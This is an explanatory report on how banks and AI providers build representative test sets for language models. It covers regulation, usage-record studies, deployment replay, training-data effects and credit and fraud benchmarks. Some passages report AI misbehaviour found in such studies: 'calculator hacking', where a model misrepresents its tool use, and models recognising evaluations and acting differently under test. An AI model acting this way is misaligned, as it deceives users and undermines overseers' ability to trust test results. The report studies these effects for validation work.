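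The answers that people grade must also represent the use being tested. Suppose an automatic grader accepts 93% of 2,000 answers. In a random sample of 200 of those answers, the grader accepts 92% and people accept 88%. Subtracting the 4-point difference from 93% gives a corrected estimate of 89%. If the 200 answers were all about cards, the correction might be wrong for mortgages.

### What examiners may ask

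US regulators left generative AI out of their April 2026 guidance on model risk, but they still examine how banks use it. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (American Banker, 2026), Stanley argued that the technology moves too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, but that banks still have a duty to face its risks. The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* similarly called many principles of model risk management a good starting point.

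On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for this work in Bulletin 2026-54. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) takes its title from a recent executive order's name for AI. The framework has sixteen components and covers uses that include credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. According to a footnote, it applies more to generative and agentic systems because the April guidance already covers other models.

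The first component is a defined purpose and permitted use. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what a system is and is not designed to do, who may use it, which data it may read and when a person must step in. A validator would get most of the information needed to define the target population from that document. For the complaints model, it might list the three products and exclude complaints from customers who are suing the bank.

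The framework lists representativeness under data governance, along with data quality, lineage, access and retention. The list applies to data throughout a system's life, including the prompts, outputs and logs that the system creates. This is broad enough to cover a test set, but the summary does not mention a required comparison or a threshold. The component on model risk suggests adapting validation to the consequences of a use, how fast the system changes and its reliance on outside models. Under performance monitoring, a bank may track both average results and rare events that could cause serious harm, which supports having a separate sample for complaints about discrimination.

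None of this binds banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reported that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. The framework therefore only weakly supports the claim that regulators require testing for each use, but it is good evidence that examiners will organise their questions around uses.

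The framework also helps answer the objection that testing every use would take too much work. A bank with 300 uses and 600 test cases for each would have to label 180,000 cases. At three minutes a case, that is 9,000 hours, or about a year's work for five people. The OCC advises examiners to match their scrutiny to the possible consequences of a failure and to how much authority the system has, rather than to its technical sophistication. For example, it says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. A bank could reasonably give the drafting tool 50 test cases and put the effort saved into testing the agent.

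State regulators published their own guide for examiners on 16 September 2026. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors said in its announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, that the guide covers state-chartered banks and state-licensed lenders and other nonbank firms. Pape reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) that the guide sets out questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, and that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. PYMNTS reported in *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) that the guide includes generative AI. By November, state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision and setting more concrete expectations for how banks document its use, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026).

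### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the data for a high-risk system to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" in view of the system's intended purpose. The data must also reflect the place and setting in which people will use the system, as far as that purpose requires. For example, German loan applications would be a poor test set for a system intended for Portugal.

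In banking, the high-risk category covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores. The Act expressly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. The category concerns natural persons, so it does not cover loans to companies. It also does not cover tools that only sort complaints. The Act originally required these duties to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

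A bank can't always leave these duties to the developer of the language model. If the bank turns a general-purpose system into a credit-scoring system, Article 25 treats it as the provider of a high-risk system and gives it a provider's duties. Under Article 26, a bank that uses someone else's high-risk system must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose.

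Article 10 only partly supports the case for testing each use. It makes purpose the standard, but applies that standard to training data as well as test data. An exception covers systems developed without techniques that involve training a model, where only the test data have to comply. A bank that just writes instructions for a language model might claim this exception, since it trains nothing itself. The claim could easily fail, because someone else trained the model the system depends on.

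### Training data that nobody has examined

Critics of testing by use can reply that a test finds only the errors that occur in it. Even if the model sorts all 600 complaints correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 0.5%, or 50 complaints a month. A fault that appears only with an unusual phrase could go unnoticed for a long time.

This is a real limit, but examining the training data would seldom remove it. Nobody can read trillions of words and predict how a model will handle one odd complaint. The bank can usefully ask the vendor specific questions about the data and use the answers to decide where to test more. Independent Banker's *AI risk management guides for community banks* describes a framework that helps small banks ask vendors such questions.

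Secrecy about training data also makes public test cases risky, because a bank can't check whether the model was trained on them. The CFPB has published many consumers' complaints online, so a language model may have been trained on them, along with the product and issue recorded for each. A bank that built its test set from that collection could overestimate the model's accuracy on new complaints. Unpublished complaints that the bank received after the model's training ended are much safer to test on.

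The objection is strongest when outcomes arrive late. Testing a language model that predicts default involves the same two-year wait and difficulties with rejected applicants as testing a scorecard. The model's training data may also include later events, such as a large local employer's closure in 2025, which the model could use to "predict" the defaults of people who borrowed in 2024. A scorecard's builders can prevent this by excluding information from after the application date, but a bank can't remove what a language model has already learned. For such uses, testing by use is much weaker than it is for complaints, and the bank at least has to know what period the training data cover.

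### Assistants with no fixed mix of requests

Many banks use language models as general office assistants. Independent Banker quotes an adviser who says community banks are starting to use Copilot, Claude and ChatGPT to summarise emails and draft documents. Staff can ask these tools for almost anything. The Consumer Bankers Association concedes that new technology may make it harder to test every scenario before launch.

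A bank can still calculate limits on overall accuracy without knowing the exact mix of complaints. If the complaints model's accuracy is between 70% and 95% for every product, its overall accuracy must also be in that range. If the bank is also confident that cards will make up at least half of complaints and small businesses at most 30%, overall accuracy can't fall below 86.5%. The later mix in the example is the worst one those assumptions allow.

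These calculations require a complete list of the kinds of request. If an assistant correctly answers 93% of requests of the listed kinds, but 10% of all requests fit none of them, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 83.7% to 93.7%. A bank can reduce the unlisted share by sampling staff requests during a trial and adding new categories. Trial volunteers may ask for different things from colleagues who start using the tool later, so the bank should repeat the sampling after the full launch.

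Alternatively, the bank can narrow the use, for example by letting the assistant draft emails but blocking it from answering questions about lending law. If the bank needs assurance about legal answers, it can test those separately. This objection is therefore decisive only against a single accuracy figure for an unrestricted assistant.

### Agents that create their own later inputs

An AI agent that handles a complaint might read it, search the customer's account, write to the customer and then act on the reply. A validator can sample complaints at random, but the agent's later inputs depend on what it does. If it searches the wrong account at the second step, it will face a situation at the third step that isn't in any human employee's records.

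Testing each step on recorded human cases can therefore be very misleading. Suppose an agent gets 98% of steps right when each one starts from a human's correct work. It would complete only 67% of 20-step jobs correctly, assuming that errors are independent and any error ruins the job. An agent will do better if it detects and corrects its mistakes, and may do worse if an early mistake leads to others.

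The remedy is to sample whole jobs. The validator draws starting complaints at random, lets the agent work in a copy of the bank's systems, and judges both the final result and any harmful action along the way. Some cases need repeated runs because an agent may act differently each time. But the validator learns more about the bank's work as a whole from running 300 complaints once each than from running 30 complaints ten times each.

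The sample of starting cases can be representative even though nobody knows the later inputs in advance. The copy of the bank's systems is the weak point, because somebody has to simulate the customers' replies, and real customers may be angrier or less clear. A sensible bank would first let the agent propose actions for staff to approve and then compare the situations the agent encounters with those in the test. A banking adviser quoted by Independent Banker thinks the industry has not yet caught up with the risks of agents that move money, and wants an accreditation process for outside agents. Accreditation could check an agent's general safeguards, but each bank would still need to test the agent on its own jobs.

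### Providers that change the model

A bank can approve a model in March and find in June that the provider has replaced it. The sample of complaints still represents the job, but the test results describe a model that the bank no longer uses. The bank has to run the test again, which is quick because the complaints already have labels.

Testing both versions on the same complaints also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose only the old version was right on 30 of the 600 complaints, and only the new version was right on 12. Accuracy on the test set has fallen by 3 points, with a margin of error of about 2.1, so the decline is probably real. If the bank had tested the versions on separate sets of 600, the margin would have been about 4.2 points, and the same decline could easily have been due to chance. The validator should also compare the versions for each product, because an improvement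 on cards could hide a decline on mortgages.

This works only if the bank knows about the change and has time to test. Many providers offer fixed versions but eventually withdraw them, and a provider may change the filters or software around a model without changing the model's name. Rerunning a small part of the sample every week can reveal large unannounced changes. The bank also needs a contract that requires the provider to announce changes in advance, and the notice period should be at least as long as the bank's testing and approval process.

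## The view that the deployment distribution can be estimated from usage records

A bank that tests a language model on complaints from its own customers learns little about how well the model works for anyone else. The model's provider has to judge it for all its users, and can record what they ask. A model's deployment distribution is the mix of inputs it receives in use. On this view, nobody knows that distribution before launch, but the provider can measure it afterwards from these records, build tests that match it and run them on the next version.

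Usage records don't have the gap that rejected applicants leave in a lender's records, because a provider can record a request even if the model refuses it. The provider can also grade most answers within minutes, as the bank could with its complaints. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. A random sample of 10,000 messages would be enough to estimate any topic's share to within about 1 percentage point.

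### How Clio summarises private conversations

People tell language models about their illnesses, their employers and their customers, so a provider has good reason not to let analysts read a random sample. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has a language model do the reading instead. Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights. It works in six steps:

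1. Analysts draw a random sample of conversations.
2. For each conversation, software records simple facts such as the number of turns, and a language model writes a short description of the task, leaving out private details.
3. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the conversations into clusters.
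4. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of the cutoff.
5. A language model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, again without private details. A further check removes any summary that still contains them.
6. Clio arranges thousands of clusters under a few dozen broad headings.

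Each cluster's share of the conversations gives an estimate of the mix of requests. A provider can then build a test set much as the bank did for its complaints, by drawing cases from each cluster and weighting the results by the cluster's share. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so the provider could update the shares often.

To check the method, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The errors distort the estimated shares of rare uses most. Suppose there are 20 categories and the misplaced 6% are spread evenly over the wrong ones. A category with a true share of 10% would appear to have 9.7%, but one with a true share of 1% would appear to have 1.25%, which is a quarter too high. Real conversations are probably messier than artificial ones, so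 the errors in practice may be larger.

The privacy cutoff also hides rare uses. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, a cutoff of 50 conversations removes every cluster with a share below 0.05%. A larger sample would keep more of these clusters, but k-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, so a rare use can also be merged into a larger cluster with a vaguer title. When Anthropic investigates misuse, it turns the cutoff off and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts. The provider can therefore study rare uses that outsiders cannot find in its published figures.

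### What usage studies found

The largest published study of ChatGPT use is *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues. Language models classified the messages, and the HBS AI Institute notes that no researcher saw their content. The latest figures for Claude are in the June 2026 Economic Index report (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers outside these companies mostly use public collections such as WildChat, whose creators gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations.

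| Records | Sample | Users and products left out |
|---|---|---|
| *How People Use ChatGPT* | About 1.1 million conversations, May 2024 to June 2025 | Business accounts, under-18s and people who opted out of training |
| Clio | 1 million conversations on Claude.ai | Team and Enterprise accounts, and companies that connect their own software to Claude |
| Economic Index, June 2026 | A slice of every day's conversations | Companies that connect to Claude through another firm's service |
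| WildChat | Conversations from 2023 and 2024 | Everyone who did not volunteer |

The mix of requests differs greatly between providers. National Review reported that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned computer programming, and writing made up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that coding made up 36% of its sample of Claude conversations. The studies used different units and may have defined coding differently, but this probably doesn't explain so large a gap. Treating the two coding shares as samples from one population gives a population stability index (PSI) of 0.81, more than three times the level at which a validator would consider rebuilding a scorecard. A test set matched to ChatGPT usage would therefore represent Claude usage poorly.

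The mix also changes with the calendar. In Anthropic's June report, personal use made up about 35% of conversations in chat and Cowork (a product for longer tasks) on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. That difference alone gives a PSI of about 0.09. Requests about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Anthropic's previous report used conversations from 5 to 12 February, according to PPC Land, so it missed that spike. Anthropic has since adopted continuous sampling, which makes its records more useful for building a test.

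Public collections are easier to obtain but less like ordinary use. Tamkin and colleagues found that WildChat contained many requests for prompts to give to image generators, and that LMSYS-1M-Chat contained more attempts to test the models' abilities and limits. Coding was common in both, as it was on Claude.ai. A bank would find few requests like its own in either collection.

### Replaying real conversations before release

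A provider can also give old requests to a new model and see how it responds. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, does this:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Remove identifying details, keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
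2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and have a grading model count the known kinds, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool.
4. Treat each rate as a forecast. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out OpenAI employees, Enterprise and API customers, temporary chats, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They also left out any conversation with an attached file, so one in which a customer uploaded a bank statement would not be in the sample.

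OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 in its forecasts of how often a model misbehaves. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000 messages, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. In many categories of misbehaviour, GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2, so assuming no change would also have produced some good forecasts. For GPT-5.4, the replay was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better.

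Williams and colleagues point out that the replay was more accurate than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because choosing those categories guarantees that the no-change forecast is wrong by at least that factor in all 11, and nobody knows before release which categories they will be.

The evidence that the replay can predict the direction of a change is stronger. For 84% of changes of that size across the GPT-5 series, it correctly predicted whether misbehaviour would rise or fall. OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, covers only some categories. In those categories, the replay was right in 12 of 13 cases and the existing test was right in 7. A developer deciding whether to release a model may find it more useful to know that a problem is about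 to get worse than to know its precise rate.

The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 21 times as high, at 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own time in service. The mix of requests then matched real use, so any large remaining error had to come from differences between the replay software and the real product. These differences caused most of the biggest errors, and without them the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This supports the view that past requests are a good guide to future ones, at least between similar models.

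Agent sessions are harder to replay because an agent's later inputs depend on its own actions. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees and had a language model simulate the files, websites and other tools that the agent would have used. A second model compared a real session with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulating model had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

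The replay can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Providers could replay more of the conversations likely to produce failures and then correct the rates by weighting, as builders of fraud models do when they discard genuine payments. They would still need tests designed to provoke the most dangerous failures.

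### Requests that older models never received

Last year's records can't contain requests that people make only because a model has improved. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Before the launch, ordinary customers had made no requests that used this ability, so there were none to replay. Tamkin and colleagues report that the company had tested the model for risks but knew it could not anticipate them all, so it ran Clio on the computer-use conversations after the launch.

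A small share of new requests can make a forecast very inaccurate. Suppose a model misbehaves 10 times per 100,000 on familiar requests. If 2% of requests are of a new kind and the model misbehaves on 1% of those, the overall rate is about 30 per 100,000, three times the forecast. Weighting can't correct this error because the usage records contain no requests of the new kind, a problem known as lack of support.

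The mix of familiar uses also shifts. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, an article about the working paper, reports that the share of ChatGPT use unrelated to work rose from 53% in 2024 to 73% in 2025. That gives a population stability index of 0.17, enough for a bank validator to investigate. The Decoder reported that the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai fell from 24% of traffic to 19% in the three months to February 2026.

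Defenders of usage records can reply that these shifts are gradual and that a provider can replay last month's requests instead of last year's. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more during a single model's time in service than from one model to the next. They caution that OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those periods, which may explain some of the variation, and that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do.

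For such a jump, a provider can release the model to a small share of users, study their requests and then expand access. But the first users may be unusual. Anthropic describes its early adopters as highly technical, while its most recent users bring tasks from lower-paid work. Choosing the first users at random, instead of inviting volunteers, avoids much of this problem. Even randomly chosen users need time to discover what a new model can do, though, just as fraudsters need time to adapt to a new fraud model.

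### Users and companies missing from the records

Access rules and contracts determine whose requests a provider can study. The published studies leave out many business customers, which is the most important gap for a bank because those customers' requests probably differ from consumers' requests. Even the same task can look different in another product. Anthropic found that producing a blog post or article took 13 rounds of discussion in a typical chat or Cowork conversation, but a single instruction in a typical session of Claude Code, its programming agent.

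As with rejected loan applicants, weighting can correct for the missing customers if their requests differ from the rest only in recorded characteristics, such as topic and length. Otherwise, the provider can report a range for the model's rate of misbehavior. Suppose the missing customers are businesses that account for 30% of traffic, and the model misbehaves 20 times per 100,000 requests from everyone else. If the rate for business customers is between half and double that, the overall rate is between 17 and 26 per 100,000. This range may be narrow enough to decide whether to release the model, though it is of little use for estimating the rate for any one customer.

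A provider can close some of these gaps. Anthropic runs Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations, although it excludes certain customers whose contracts forbid it to keep their data. A customer with such a contract could replay its own stored requests before adopting a new version. But people who have never had access, because of where they live or what the service costs, have no requests to replay. Their absence matters only once the provider plans to serve them, because they then become part of the target population. The same happened with the self-employed when the invented bank planned to lend to them.

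### What a bank can learn from a provider's records

A bank can't inspect the conversations behind a provider's forecast. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of AI companies hold most data on real use, and that their published analyses often answer the companies' own questions. In a spring 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) names them as a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic collected the data and gave the groups only aggregate results. The pilot provided useful outside scrutiny, but a bank's validator still couldn't check the sample.

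Outsiders can replay public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 WildChat conversations for each of three models. The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private records, and they were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time. That is better than guessing, and impressive for conversations recorded up to three years earlier with much weaker models, but it is too inaccurate for a bank that has set a maximum error rate. The researchers tested the method only on OpenAI's models, and WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT, so it may work less well for other companies' models.

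Full access to the provider's records would not solve the bank's main problem, because the provider's population differs from the bank's. Suppose a model makes serious errors on 2% of all requests, and summaries of financial documents make up 0.5% of its traffic. If the model gets 20% of those summaries wrong, they add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. The provider could estimate the 2% perfectly, and the bank would still not know about the 20%. A bank can ask the provider for the error rate in the cluster closest to its own use, but it also needs a test sample from its own work.

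The provider's figures still help with risks too rare for a bank to measure. With 600 test cases, a bank will almost certainly miss a fault that occurs once in 50,000 messages. A provider that replays a million messages should find about 20 cases, and the bank can ask whether any of them resembled its own requests.

### Models that recognise tests

Even a perfectly representative set of requests can give a misleading failure rate if the model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. The test then measures the failure rate on those requests under test conditions, but the provider wants to know the rate in use. This difference resembles a concept shift, so choosing or weighting the requests more carefully can't correct it.

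Newer models often suspect that they are being tested, and further training can increase this awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares an early and a late version of a model from one training run. The rate of test awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. According to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), those tests indicate that several properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening, so test awareness may become harder to detect.

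A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility, but OpenAI's alignment researchers write that such awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the company's newest models. In 43% of the transcripts, reviewers who examined the model's internal workings linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, another recent Claude model. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a validator can't adjust the test results for the effect.

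This objection applies much more strongly to purpose-built tests than to replayed conversations. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the cases in each conventional test as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It labelled only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. A provider worried that its model recognises tests therefore has a good reason to use more real requests in them.

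GPT-5.2 is an older model, and this reassuring result may not hold for a newer one, which might detect smaller clues, such as stale news or earlier replies in a style unlike its own. The provider should repeat the comparison for every new model, using that model as the judge.

Checking forecasts after release is a further safeguard, because a model that behaved better in the replay than in use would misbehave more often than predicted. Calculator hacking did occur more often than predicted. Williams and colleagues suspect that such errors came mainly from a difference in the software that generated the replies, which OpenAI has since corrected. If the gap reappears with the corrected software, test recognition will become a more plausible explanation.

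## The view that broad training and direct testing make the comparison unnecessary

A bank can choose test cases by sampling its complaints, and a provider by sampling its users' requests, without knowing what is in the model's training data. A third view holds that nobody needs to know, and that a validator should test what a general-purpose model can do rather than check whether its training data resemble the target population.

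Resemblance between the development data and the target population is only indirect evidence of how well a model performs. Lenders rely on it because repayment takes so long to observe, but even they can use Kruger and colleagues' test to measure prediction errors instead when they pool loan data. On this view, a bank has little use for the indirect evidence if its staff can check a model's answers in minutes.

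Broad training strengthens the argument. A scorecard built on salaried borrowers contains no information about the self-employed, but a language model's training text covers accounting, tax law and thousands of other subjects. The model can also do many tasks its developer never planned for.

Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024) offer a possible explanation in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. For two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), they worked out which documents in part of the training text had most influenced particular answers. For factual questions, each answer depended on a mostly different set of documents. For three simple kinds of mathematical problem, the same documents often influenced the answers to many problems of the same kind, and those documents often demonstrated a method using formulae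 or code.

A model that has learned a method can apply it to numbers that appear nowhere in its training text. Comparing the topics of training documents with those of a bank's requests would then measure the wrong thing, because the model needs documents that demonstrate the right method, whatever their topic. But this evidence concerns simple mathematics, and a bank also needs models to get facts right.

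### Does closeness to the training data still predict performance?

If models do worse on cases unlike their training data, a validator who ignores those data misses a useful warning. Early studies found a strong link between how often terms appeared in the training data and how well models handled them. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often each number appeared in the Pile, a public collection of text, and gave arithmetic questions to models trained on it. Given two worked examples, GPT-J-6B got 36% of multiplications right. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most common tenth than when it was among the rarest tenth. For addition, the gap was 17 points.

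Common numbers may be easier to multiply by, as 10 and 20 are. That can't explain everything, because accuracy also differed by more than 20 points between 23 and 24, which seem about equally hard.

McCoy and colleagues argued more generally in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that training language models to predict likely text should make them do better when the right answer is likely text, even on purely mechanical tasks. Their follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), tested OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason before answering. One task was to decode messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The rule is the same for every message, but o1 decoded 92% correctly when the answer was the most probable kind of text and 47% when it was the least probable. Amounts and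 account numbers on a bank statement are also improbable text, so a bank should test whether a model copies them correctly.

Udandarao and colleagues reported in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) that models that match images with text need exponentially more examples of a concept to make steady gains in accuracy on it. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 pictures of a concept raised accuracy from 50% to 60%, reaching 70% would take about 100,000.

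Developers have long since replaced all these models. More recent work includes a better experiment, because the researchers changed the training data themselves. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models from scratch on different collections of web text and measured how close each collection's mix of words was to a test's:

distance = −Σ *Q*(*w*) × log₂ *P*(*w*)

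Here *Q*(*w*) is a word's share of the test and *P*(*w*) is its share of the training text. If every word in the test became twice as common in the training text, the distance would fall by one bit.

For the largest models, with 3.36 billion parameters, the collection whose mix of words was closer to the test's gave higher accuracy on all eight tests. The researchers then filtered one collection to bring its words closer to those of seven target tests, and trained new models on equal amounts of text. Accuracy on the target tests rose by about 14 percentage points per bit, with no such trend on four other tests. Nearly every word in the tests appeared in every collection, so covering the tests' vocabulary did not make the collections equally good. But these models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers scored them on the answer to which they assigned the highest probability.

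The measured effect of rare words can depend on the scoring method. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested models on grammar using common and rare words. On one construction, average accuracy fell from 87% with common words to 73% with the rarest when the models answered yes or no, but only from 67% to 65% when answers were scored by the probabilities the models assigned. On another construction, the accuracy of a model with 31 billion parameters fell from 61% to 38% when scored by probabilities but stayed at 92% or 93% on yes-or-no questions. *Lexical Popularity* (Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli, 2026) altered the words in test questions and found that performance depended on overlap with the training text, though less for formal tasks such as grammar.

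### Chess positions and rare programming languages

Larger commercial models are harder to study because their developers don't disclose the training text. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, avoided this problem by using chess positions whose familiarity they could estimate. They took 500 positions that each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of masters' games, and made 500 by playing random moves from the start of a game and another 500 by scattering pieces on the board. They asked each model for the best move.

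| Model, at its lowest reasoning setting | Illegal moves, familiar positions | After random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The rise in illegal moves is good evidence that unfamiliarity matters. Good moves may be harder to find in a strange position, but the rules for legal moves are the same in every position. Gemini's figures are better evidence than Claude's, because 14% of Claude's answers across all positions were not in valid chess notation, and Pleiss and colleagues counted those as illegal.

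Moderate reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss per move from about 8.5 pawns to 3.0 in the scattered positions, counting an illegal move as a loss of 10, and from about 0.5 to 0.1 in familiar positions. Pleiss and colleagues emphasise that the ratio of the loss in scattered positions to the loss in familiar ones grew from 16 to 25. But the absolute gap shrank by almost two-thirds, which would matter more to a bank that pays for each error.

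*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on the same 80 programming problems in common and obscure languages, with full documentation for the obscure languages. The table shows the best result across all models and prompting methods.

| Language | Public code repositories | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
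| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 3% |

Models scored far lower in these languages than in Python, but scarce training data can't be the only cause. Models did best in Befunge-98, which has fewer repositories than Brainfuck or Whitespace. The inventors of these languages also made them awkward on purpose, and a human programmer would struggle with them too. Adding solved examples to the instructions raised scores by less than one percentage point on average, which is evidence against the idea that a few examples can make up for unfamiliarity.

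A case's distance from the training data seems to matter mainly when the case is of an unfamiliar kind. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) studied models that write programs. On problems like those in training, solved and failed cases were about equally close to the nearest training example, but on unfamiliar kinds of problem the solved cases were closer. Diverse training data also made the models more robust across domains, as defenders of broad training would expect.

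Models are also weak on rare facts. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports that when several models were trained further on new documents, the best predictor of whether a model learned an updated fact was how often the person, place or organisation it concerned appeared. For some of the rarest, no model learned the updated facts. A bank should therefore expect more errors about a small local employer than about a national one.

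The claim that closeness to the training data no longer matters is wrong for the models in these studies, the newest of which date from early 2026, though stronger models may depend on it less. The advice to test directly is sounder, because nobody could have calculated Gemini's 52% illegal-move rate from a measure of distance. A validator can use what is known about the training data to choose where to test, but still has to run the test.

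### Language models on credit and fraud data

Predicting default from a table of facts is a hard case for broad training, because most text doesn't link individual borrowers' characteristics to whether they repaid. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) tested how well three small open models could predict loan repayment without examples. Their AUCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.67, compared with 0.73 for LightGBM, a conventional model trained on past loans. In *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026), a GPT model with a simple prompt predicted both loan status and investors' returns less accurately than conventional models. Its raw predictions of returns were less accurate than always guessing the average return.

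Giving a language model labelled examples narrows the gap. In *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, Datta and Prahallad (2026) gave one a few labelled cases from a public file of credit card customers. The language model still ranked customers less well than a random forest, with an AUC of 0.72 against 0.79, but it caught 47% of defaulters, more than any other single model they tried. A lender that can choose the cutoff should give more weight to the ranking, because lowering the cutoff catches more defaulters with any model.

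The clearest evidence comes from fraud. Tan, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs*, tested open models on four public datasets, first unaided and then with 20 similar past transactions, each labelled as fraud or genuine. They scored the results by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model catches most frauds and raises few false alarms. These are the results for Gemma 3-12B:

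| Dataset | Unaided | With 20 similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| CCF | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| CCFRAUD | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| PAYSIM | 0.00 | 0.71 |

The unaided model caught every fraud on PAYSIM, but nearly all its alerts were false. With examples, the language models became competitive with conventional models in several settings, though they generally still performed worse.

The language model failed until its prompt included past cases from the population it was judging. Those cases serve the same purpose as a development sample, even though the model receives them in the prompt rather than in training. If the bank retrieves them only from payments it approved, the prompt will contain no examples of the payments the bank used to block, and the validator again faces the selection problem described earlier. For tasks like this one, broad training did not remove the need to compare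 the development data with the target population, and a direct test would have revealed the failure but not how to fix it.

### What a clean test result can prove

Suppose a model passes 3,000 trials without a failure. If it fails each trial with probability *p*, the chance of passing them all is (1 − *p*)^3,000. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so at 95% confidence the true failure rate could be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of trials.

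| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
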